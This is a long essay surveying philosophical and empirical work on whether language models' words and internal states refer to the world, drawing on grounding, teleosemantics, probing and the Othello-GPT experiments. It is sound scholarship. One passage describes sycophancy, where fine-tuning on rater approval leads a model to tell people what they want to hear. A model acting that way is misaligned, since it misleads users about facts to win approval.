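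The dictionary in which KAV could mean either "up" or "husband" shows that conceptual roles can leave a word's meaning undetermined, since both readings give the words the same relations to one another. More text would rule out one reading, and translation offers some evidence of how much text alone can settle. Piantadosi and Hill describe programs that match up the word vectors of two languages and translate between them without being given any pairs of corresponding words. This is much like learning Chinese as a second language from Harnad's dictionary, but the programs still connect words only with other words.

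No amount of text would reveal some differences in what words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have written the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. On their view, a model trained on text has only part of the meaning of "water".

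### Do a language model's words refer?

Putnam used Twin Earth to argue that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. This view, *externalism*, suggests a different reply to Bender and Koller. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) disputes the claim in premise 2 that models receive only form. The text that models learn from also has a history, which may connect its words to the world even if the models know nothing about it.

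Their example is Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

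Experts can also fix what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

A language model could learn from the same sentence as Luke and then write that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke has no experience with Peano either, so the model's lack of experience can't be what prevents the name from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to have settled this, but they think models are more like Luke than like ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand.

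*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that being around other speakers is not enough. Saul Kripke, the philosopher who developed the idea of these historical chains, held that you borrow a name's reference by *intending* to use it as the people you got it from did. If you hear "Peano" and decide to give the name to your cat, you are no longer talking about the mathematician. A model without intentions can't borrow reference this way. Luke's case doesn't answer the objection, because Luke presumably does intend to talk about whoever others call "Peano". Defenders of the model would have to show that it has something like this intention, or that it can refer without one.

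Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may not understand them. When you photocopy Luke's message, the name on the copy still refers to Peano, but the photocopier hasn't learned any logic. A language model differs from a photocopier because it writes new sentences, but Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words refer, and leave open whether the model itself does. Bender and Koller asked what a model could learn, and someone can use a word without having learned its history.

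### Does the problem depend on a theory of meaning?

Gubelmann argues that models don't need to solve the grounding problem, because it comes from a particular theory of the mind, which Fodor did much to develop. According to this theory, people think in an internal language whose symbols the brain manipulates by rules. Nobody is aware of using these symbols, which raises the question of how they could mean anything. But language models are neural networks, and Gubelmann sees no good reason to suppose that they have such a language.

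The words language models write are symbols too, but Gubelmann thinks they seem to need grounding only if you assume that words get their meaning by being matched with things. He prefers a pragmatic theory, in which language is a social practice and a word's meaning depends on the rules for using it correctly. For example, you know what "hello" means if you know when to say it, and you don't have to match it with an object.

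Gubelmann suggests telling practical grounding problems from philosophical ones by asking whether they would go away if theorists thought about them differently. A robot that can't find the coconut still won't find it, whatever anyone thinks about meaning. But the worry about a model that already gives perfect answers might disappear if we gave up the idea that meaning consists of matching words with things.

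His history is only partly right. Harnad was asking about symbols in the mind, but his dictionary and Searle's room contain ordinary Chinese, and many people find those examples puzzling without having heard of Fodor's theory. Defenders of the pragmatic theory also have to say whether a model takes part in the practice of using language or is just something that people use in it. Bender and Koller point out that the slogan "meaning is use" refers to what people do with language in the world, such as asking for help, not to how words are distributed in text. Producing output that follows the rules of English isn't enough to show that a model takes part, because a sentence in a phrase book can follow them too.

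### Borrowed grounding

The recent sceptics don't deny that models perform well. According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they work with text whose authors have already connected their words to the world. They use a branch of mathematics called category theory to compare two routes from a question to an answer. On one, a person reads reliable sources and draws conclusions. On the other, the person asks a model and interprets its reply. For a question *h*, the model's answer is sound if

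P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that everything the answer says is something an ideal reader could have concluded from the sources. When a chatbot told an Air Canada customer about a refund rule the airline didn't have, it failed this test. The authors count such "hallucinations" as a result of how models work and not as bugs that engineers can remove.

The formula is only a standard for judging answers, so it doesn't show that models lack grounding. Even a fully grounded person who misremembered the refund rule would fail it. The argument about grounding depends instead on the diagram's arrow for direct experience of the world, which the person has and the model doesn't. Floridi and colleagues say that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.

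But most people who know this fact also learned it from what others said or wrote. Floridi and colleagues accept that someone can be connected to Paris through reliable documents or through a community of people who know about it. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that models could be connected in the same way, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why this works for people and not for machines. Their first reason is that people have experience of other things. Their second is that people can take responsibility for what they say, defending a claim or withdrawing it when someone challenges them. This is also their answer to Gubelmann, who had pointed to the feedback that models receive in training. They reply that this feedback adjusts a model's weights but gives it no reasons that it could accept or reject.

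They apply the first reason so strictly that they deny grounding even to a robot with cameras, because it processes digital images, which are representations and not direct experience. The same argument would deny grounding to humans unless they can say why the signals from a human eye are different. If the difference is that people consciously experience what they see, then the argument is about consciousness, and it no longer explains why a machine's words couldn't be about Paris.

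Harnad agrees that models are ungrounded but disagrees about what they lack. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply on his website, he calls the experience arrow a "pale abstraction" of what grounding takes, which is the ability to *do* things with the objects that words refer to. He adds in a conversation on the same page that this ability doesn't require feeling, so a robot could have it. He prefers to say that models are "cheating", since they pass tests of conversation with a superhuman set of crib notes instead of the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

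He distinguishes having grounding from passing it on. If you know what horses and stripes are, a chatbot can teach you what a zebra is, just as a dictionary can. The words in the definition have to be grounded for you, but not for the chatbot. This explains how a system with no grounding could be an excellent teacher. It doesn't show that chatbots lack grounding, because a teacher who understood zebras would help you in the same way.

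### Why do ungrounded models do so well?

Harnad admits that he didn't expect ChatGPT to be nearly as good as it is. In 1990 he suspected that ungrounded programs would perform worse than we do. He still thinks that models have no grounding at all, so he needs another explanation for their success. In his 2025 paper, a long conversation with GPT-4, he suggests, as a hunch, that language itself contains helpful "biases" that show up only in enormous quantities of text.

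| Bias | The idea behind it |
|---|---|
| Borrowed grounding | People with grounded words wrote the text that the model learned from |
| Circular definitions | A dictionary's words are so closely connected that about 1,000 of them can define the rest |
| Mirroring | In people, producing language and understanding it are closely linked |
| Iconicity | The overall pattern of what people say may resemble the world they are talking about |
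| Categorical perception | Learning a category makes its members seem more alike, and neural networks show a similar effect |
| Laws of thought | Chomsky conjectured that there are limits on what people can think, which would also limit what they write |

Colour is the standard example of categorical perception. Two shades of green look more alike than a green and a blue, even when the physical difference is the same for both pairs. This effect is innate for colours, but people can develop weaker versions of it by learning new categories. A network would separate categories more easily if it exaggerated the differences between them in the same way.

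Iconicity is the most interesting of the six, and the most awkward for Harnad. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. But people write much more about cats on mats than about mats on cats, and Harnad wonders whether billions of such patterns give a large body of text a shape that resembles the world. A language model might detect this shape, though no human could read enough text to do so.

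If he is right, a model that has learned only from text could contain something like a map of the world. Harnad would say that the map means nothing to the model. But a system with such a map would be very different from a man matching squiggles, and it would have learned more from form than Bender and Koller thought possible. Researchers can look for such maps inside a model, but if they find one, they will still have to explain what makes it a map of our world rather than a pattern that happens to match it.

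## What makes a machine's internal state stand for something in the world?

A pattern inside a machine can match something in the world without being about it. Fire causes smoke, so anyone who sees smoke can learn that something is burning. But smoke doesn't represent fire the way the word "fire" does. If carrying information were enough, almost everything would be a representation, since every effect carries some information about its cause.

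Resemblance alone is also not enough to make an internal state stand for something, because it can occur by chance. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog would still not have a map of the galaxy, because the positions of the asteroids make no difference to how well the frog does.

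Smoke also can't be wrong about whether there is a fire. If a smoke machine fills a concert hall, the smoke hasn't made a mistake, but a person who shouts "Fire!" has.

### How can an internal state be wrong?

As the white cup under the red lamp showed, a state that simply meant whatever caused it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to get round this in the 1980s. He began with a strict notion of carrying information, which he called *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions,

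P(C | R) = 1

In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates a visitor. Indication alone leaves no room for error, because a bell that rings for a squirrel doesn't indicate a visitor at all. Dretske therefore suggested that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function.

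On the usual account, a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, which is why animals still have hearts. The noise didn't help keep them alive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, so we can say that something is wrong with it. Learning can also give a state a function, if the learner keeps the state because of what it does.

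Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from this tradition. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for doing so. The system must also use the information. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet these conditions. Kanizsa's triangle is a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, and some of these cells respond even where the drawing has no edge. This response counts as a misrepresentation because evolution selected the cells for detecting real edges.

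Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have each developed a theory of this kind. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that such theories explain which content a state has but not how it became a representation, because they presuppose an organised system that already uses the state to guide what it does. This is a gap in an account of how representation began, but it matters less if the question is what an existing machine's states are about. Even then, someone has to say what in the machine uses those states.

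### What is the frog snapping at?

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at an air gun pellet. A state in the frog's brain triggers the snap, and whether the pellet has fooled the frog depends on what that state represents.

| If the state means | A fly | A pellet | A small edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
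| "food" | Correct | Mistake | Correct |
| "small dark moving thing" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The frog's evolution doesn't obviously favour one row. Frogs that snapped at small dark things survived because many of those things were flies, which are nutritious. Shea asks which of these properties explains why the habit lasted. He rules out the last row because being small and dark didn't make the things nourishing, which still leaves "fly" and "food". Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, and favours "food" because the frog's stomach needs it. Neander looks at the visual system that produces the state, which is working properly when it responds to a small dark thing. On her view, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen correctly but was unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

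Dretske found the same puzzle in sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate mud without oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets have worked correctly.

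Bergman (2024) suggests that theories of this kind can accept some indeterminacy. That seems reasonable for frogs, which may have no need to distinguish flies from food. It would be much harder to accept a theory that left open whether a language model's states were about Paris or only about the word "Paris".

### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière use this theory to argue that some language models have internal states that are about the world. They begin by arguing that every sense of grounding except referential grounding only links one representation to another, the same objection they made to sensorimotor grounding. Looking up "cup" in a database, for example, helps only if the entry is already about cups. They allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them.

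A model trained on text then needs an informational link to things it has never encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the people who wrote the text provide this link. Luke could talk about the mathematician Peano because a chain of speakers led back to him, and they see a model trained on human writing as extending such chains.

Williams sees a difficulty here. People often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But text can carry information about what coconuts are like without showing where one is. Establishing an informational link is the easier half of the argument, since such links are everywhere.

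Selection is the harder half. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards, partly to make it more factually accurate. In a simplified version, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia, they prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", and the training then makes "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less so.

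Over many such questions, the procedure keeps the internal states that help the model give true answers. Whether a state helps depends partly on facts outside language, such as which city is Australia's capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the world. The states can fail at this function, but an occasional false answer doesn't count against the argument, because a state must be able to misrepresent something in order to represent it.

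The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Since models are already impressive without it, it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having states that are about something. Quite simple animals have states about their surroundings, and a very capable system might have none.

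They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A single situation, such as a cup falling off a table, can be described in a thousand different sentences. A network that keeps track of where the cup is can predict them all more efficiently than one that memorises each sentence, so training may favour states that track the situation. Their clearest evidence comes from models trained on the moves of a board game, where fixed rules connect the text tightly to the board, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

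### Can two identical models differ in meaning?

The appeal to history implies, strangely, that two identical systems can differ in whether their internal states stand for anything. Philosophers have long discussed Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. It would answer every question as the trained model does. Yet they hold that its states would be about nothing, because no training selected them and so nothing makes one answer a success and another a failure.

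Many people will find this hard to believe, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents Swampman as a challenge to theories that rely on evolutionary history. Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have states with settled content. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the Swamp LLM's states functions. An ordinary copy of a trained model doesn't raise the problem, because its weights result from the original's training.

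If they are right, researchers would need to know how a model was trained, as well as its weights, to determine what its states intrinsically mean. A critic who thinks that the Swamp LLM means just as much as its twin would need a theory based on what the states do now. That theory would have to explain, without appealing to history, why the frog's response to the pellet is a mistake.

### Why are a camera and a body not enough?

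On this account, adding a camera to a model doesn't ground its words in the world. CLIP, a vision-language model, learns to match pictures with captions. Its training corrects it only when it pairs a picture with the wrong caption, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond which captions go with which pictures.

Giving a language model a body can make just as little difference to what its states are about. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Whether the movements succeeded or failed never changed the language model, so its states are about whatever they were about before. If text-only models can have states about the world after fine-tuning, then images and bodies aren't necessary for such states either.

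But training on robot data can make a difference. In remarks on the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They think training keeps some of these models' states because those states help choose actions that have the right results. For instance, a state that helps a gripper close on a cup is useful because of where the cup is.

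This is persuasive when the training rewards success. But many robots learn by copying demonstrations, and their training corrects any difference from the demonstrator's movements, much as a language model's training corrects any difference from the text. The cup's position matters in this training only because the demonstrator was reaching for the cup. So learning from robot data alone doesn't settle whether a state is about the cup or about what a person would do next.

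Coelho Mollo and Millière also leave two questions open. Many systems now combine a language model with a memory, a search engine and other tools. If such a system has states about the world, those states might belong to the model, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system as it works through a task. Different parts may also have acquired their contents through different histories.

The other question is whether a machine's states would represent the same things our concepts do. Training might favour states that track a feature people have no word for, because tracking it improves prediction or increases reward. "Fly" and "food" are our categories, and perhaps neither is quite what the frog represents. If the same is true of a language model, a researcher who labels one of its states "Paris" may have named only the nearest human concept.

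### Does a thermostat qualify?

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms. The bend carries information about the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the strip is there because its bend does this. The bend even seems able to misrepresent the temperature, since the furnace will stay off in a cold room if the sun shines on the thermostat.

One reply is that the strip got its function from an engineer who wanted to measure temperature. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of where aboutness comes from can't rely on functions that depend on someone's intentions, because intentions are already about things.

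But people's intentions are also involved in fine-tuning. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's remarks, the reader Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can, for example, keep a motor at a steady speed. The controller adjusts the power according to how far the speed is from the target, how that error has built up and how fast it is changing. Engineers tune the controller until people judge that the motor runs well, just as they tune a language model until people judge that its answers are good.

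The comparison becomes closer if a computer tunes the controller by trying thousands of settings and keeping the ones that hold the motor steady. The controller would then have states that carry information about the motor's speed, and an automatic process would have selected its settings because they used that information well. It is hard to see how Coelho Mollo and Millière could deny that these states are about the speed. They could accept it, since they don't think having such states amounts to understanding. That would make their conclusion about language models more plausible but more modest.

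They can also defend a role for people in the training. They are asking whether a model's states have intrinsic meaning, and the fact that people helped produce a state doesn't make its meaning depend on their interpretation. Similarly, shepherds bred sheepdogs for their skill with sheep, but a sheepdog can see sheep without a shepherd interpreting it as doing so.

### Does fine-tuning select for truth or for approval?

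Real judges don't always prefer the truth. They may prefer a confident answer or one that agrees with them, and they have some false beliefs. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would reward "Sydney". *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as accurate tracking of the wrong target. The model has learned what judges approve of, which is a fact about the world but not the one its answer is supposed to report.

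Fine-tuning on human approval raises the same problem as the frog. The answers raters approve of are usually true, just as the small dark things a frog sees are usually food, so the training history includes both approval and truth. Shea asks what explains a habit's survival, and here the answer depends on how raters judge. If they check the facts, an answer's truth explains their approval, and there is a good case that the selected states are about those facts. There is no such case when raters go by tone or by what they already believe. The argument from fine-tuning may therefore work for one subject and fail for another within the same model.

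Developers can avoid relying on approval when a computer can check the answer. They now train models on programs that must pass tests and on proofs that a checker must accept. Reynolds thinks this can strengthen a model's connection with the facts, because the standard doesn't depend on what people like. But tests can be incomplete, so a program can pass them all and still not do what its users need.

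He also distinguishes having states about the world from being able to correct them. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker can't check whether a sales figure reported this morning is right. It would need a current source, such as a search engine or a sensor, and a way to detect when its answer disagreed with that source. A model could satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions without having either.

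### Are the states about the world or about text?

Williams illustrates the difference with an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that has not been retrained still names Warsaw as the capital. It succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw", but fails if its task is to answer truthfully. Williams argues that a model's training history decides which task it has. A model trained only on prediction has the task of predicting what people write, and fine-tuning on people's judgements can give it the task of answering truthfully.

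A model's overall task doesn't determine what its internal states are about. A model that only predicts text might use a state about a country's real capital as a step towards its prediction. For example, to continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one. But it might instead rely only on which words tend to occur together.

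Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. The city mentioned most often with a country isn't always its capital. For example, people may mention Sydney with Australia more often than Canberra. Researchers could rearrange a model's vectors to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately to fit the word patterns more closely. If the first change improves the model's performance more, that is evidence that the model uses the vectors to keep track of real capitals. Better performance means predicting text better if the model was trained only on prediction, or giving truer answers if it was fine-tuned for accuracy.

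Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text defined by its makers and doesn't directly represent the world. This may be true of the model as a whole, in the sense in which a scientific model represents something, but some of the language model's internal states could still be about cities.

### Is reference all or nothing?

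Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that reference is too complex, even for people, to be treated as a single connection that a state either has or lacks. One person who hears "Paris" may think of the Louvre and another of a childhood holiday. We judge that both are talking about the same city because they can tell it from Paris, Texas, draw sensible conclusions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls such a collection of abilities and associations a *referential profile*.

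People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, which language models lack. But a model can acquire parts of a profile from text, such as the difference between the two cities called Paris. Rhee therefore rejects the view that people have one fixed reference and models have none. He thinks models may have a limited kind of reference derived from human language.

This better describes the many ways a system can be partly right about Paris, but it doesn't replace the account of what makes the profile a profile of Paris. People on Twin Earth could share our whole profile for "water" without referring to water. Rhee accepts that the connection runs from the world through human practice to the text, so he needs a causal history too.

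Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, turn a similar idea into separate measurements. They ask whether a system interprets single words correctly, whether it can combine them, whether small disturbances disrupt it, and whether the mechanism responsible is there because it contributed to success. In a simple grid world, their test agent interpreted individual words accurately but failed on a new combination of them. It would have succeeded if it had combined its own interpretations by the standard rule, so the failure came from how it combined them.

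They could also compare the agent's performance with a particular mechanism on and off to show that the mechanism was helping. But they could not show that training had kept the mechanism because it helped, as a theory based on selection requires. That would require evidence about how the system was trained as well as experiments on the finished system.

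## Do models trained on text represent the world it describes?

If Harnad is right that the structure of a large body of text resembles that of the world, a language model trained on it may contain something like a map of the world. Asking the model questions is a poor way to find out, because it might name the capital of Australia by using such a map or by repeating a phrase that was common in its training text. Researchers have therefore looked for the map in the numbers inside the model.

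### How a probe works

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a given fact off a network's internal vectors. Suppose you want to know whether a network that reads stories keeps track of whether a door is open. You run it on thousands of stories, save the vector it computes at the end of each one, and label the vectors "open" or "shut". Then you train the probe on most of the vectors and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

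score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

If the score is above zero, the probe's answer is "open".

If a probe does well on new stories, the vectors contain information about whether the door is open, but the network may not have computed it. The words of the story already determine the answer, so a complicated probe might compute it from vectors that merely preserve the words. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare the results with those from the same probe on an untrained network.

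Even if the network did work out the information that a probe finds, it may not use it. With some robot policies, for example, a probe can read an instruction from the internal state even though the robot fails to follow it. To test this, researchers can change the internal state and watch the output. If they alter the vector so that the probe's answer switches from "open" to "shut", and the network then continues the story with someone bumping into the door, it was using that information.

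### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, was never shown a board. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start, and it learned to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games.

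*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the experiment with an analogy. You are playing Othello near a window, and a crow outside, which can't see the board, hears you call out the moves. It begins to call out its own moves, which are nearly always legal. Then you find that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board.

Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games alone do not explain this, because the error rate stayed low when Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.02% of the time in games that were not in its training data.

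To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with an extra layer was wrong about 1.7% of the time, against 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

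Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour, which researchers had been looking for. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. As with the frog that snaps at flies, our categories did not quite fit the internal state.

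Both groups then altered the network's internal board. Suppose a black disc, a white disc and an empty square lie in a row. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, that row would have nothing to trap. The researchers left the list of moves alone but changed the network's vectors until the probe classified the middle disc as black. If the network used its internal board, it should no longer predict Black's move to the empty square.

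They did this in thousands of positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. An error is either an illegal move the network predicted or a legal one it missed.

| Alteration | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, in positions that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, in positions that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
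| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour by adding a single vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are the most convincing evidence because no list of legal moves leads to them. The network could not have learned what to do there by remembering similar games, so it must have been using the altered board. Because of results like these, Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on prediction alone can sometimes give a network states that are about something other than text.

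The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. Yet altering the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, conclude from such findings that a network can have an internal model of its world that only partly explains its behaviour.

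More recent language models also learn Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and with enough random games all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 random games, models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch. A pretrained GPT-2 made illegal moves 74% of the time, compared with 49% without pretraining. Pretraining also hurt five of the other models at this stage, though some only slightly. Mistral was the exception, with 34% of its moves illegal after pretraining and 48% without it. What a model learns about the world from text may therefore give it little help in learning Othello.

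### Colours, directions and places

The evidence that models learn maps from ordinary text is more mixed than the evidence from Othello. Every move in the Othello training data obeys exact rules, while ordinary text contains mistakes, jokes and fiction, and nobody wrote it to describe a single situation.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in language models such as BERT with a standard three-dimensional colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So text contains some information about which colours look alike, and people born blind may learn about colours partly from such information.

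In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described small grids in text, with a 1 marking one position among zeros, and gave GPT-3 a few examples of which positions counted as "left". The model could then often label positions for directions missing from the examples, such as "right". It did the same with colours written as numerical codes. The researchers also rotated the grids so that the model couldn't rely on having read about ordinary ones.

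This bears on the computer with a temperature sensor, which couldn't tell from word counts whether a rising voltage meant "hot" or "cold". Text alone may not answer that, but if a model has learned how "hot", "warm" and "cold" are related, one or two examples could be enough to link all three words to the voltage. Similarly, Bender and Koller's octopus might need to see only a few coconuts to learn what the word refers to. However, a model may fail to apply what it learns this way. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, which found that models sometimes form a suitable representation from the examples in a prompt but don't use it when a task requires it.

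Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of places to models from the Llama 2 family and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. When plotted, the predictions formed a recognisable map of the world. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when news stories appeared. This is good evidence that text contains geographical information and that models represent it in a simple form. But the models might not use this information, even though probes can extract it. The experiment that Williams proposed with capital cities would test whether they do.

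### How closely do models' ratings of words match people's?

Another approach is to ask models the questions that psychologists ask people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on features such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. The models also rated how much people experience a thing through one of the senses, such as a flower by smelling it, or through movements of a part of the body, such as the torso.

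The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, and people's ratings with one another's. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training included images | Other features (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
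| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models matched people most closely on features that don't directly involve the body and least closely on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also found that the models trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision, and even on touch, as you would expect if images supply something that text leaves out. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, still fell short of people on every sensory scale.

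These results may underestimate what models have learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings, no better than guessing. They then trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate set. The correlation rose above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 scales.

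Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model got better at rating movement as well. Ratings for some words don't directly provide ratings for others, so the model must already have had much of the relevant information without using it in its answers. The gap that Xu and colleagues measured therefore exists partly because the model did not use information it had, just as a probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect what the network does. The result also shows that the ratings prove little about experience, since the retrained model could rate the smell of a flower much as people do without ever having smelled one.

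### Do text models and image models converge?

If text and pictures both reflect the same world, models trained on each might come to represent it in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis", named after Plato's idea that what we perceive is the shadow of a deeper reality. They took pictures with captions, found each picture's closest neighbours according to an image model, and checked how many were also neighbours according to a language model given only the captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image models. But the overlap reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

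In 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried a harder test, in which a program had to pair pictures with words using only the similarities within each set and no examples of correct pairs. The program often did better than chance on small sets. Some programs translate between two languages in a similar way, by lining up their word vectors, but here pictures take the place of one language.

Yuan and Søgaard used a similar technique on their Othello models. They aligned one model's vectors with another's without being told which positions corresponded, and the aligned vectors were very similar. They present this as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller. It does show that quite different networks extract the same structure from lists of moves. But the rules of Othello work the same way if the board is rotated 180 degrees, so random games leave open which corner is which. Someone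 would still have to point to one square to settle that. This is very little help compared with what the network learned by itself, but it is exactly the kind Harnad said symbols need.

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Pavlick considers whether language models can help explain the human mind. She argues that if a text-only model's representations don't differ measurably from a grounded model's, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to that question. This is reasonable for her purpose, but the lack of a measurable difference would not settle what the representations refer to, as the case of Twin Earth shows.

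### Good predictions without the law

Huh and colleagues expect models to converge because, as they improve, they should all approach the reality that produced their data. Astronomy offers a way to test whether accurate prediction leads there. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples:

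F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

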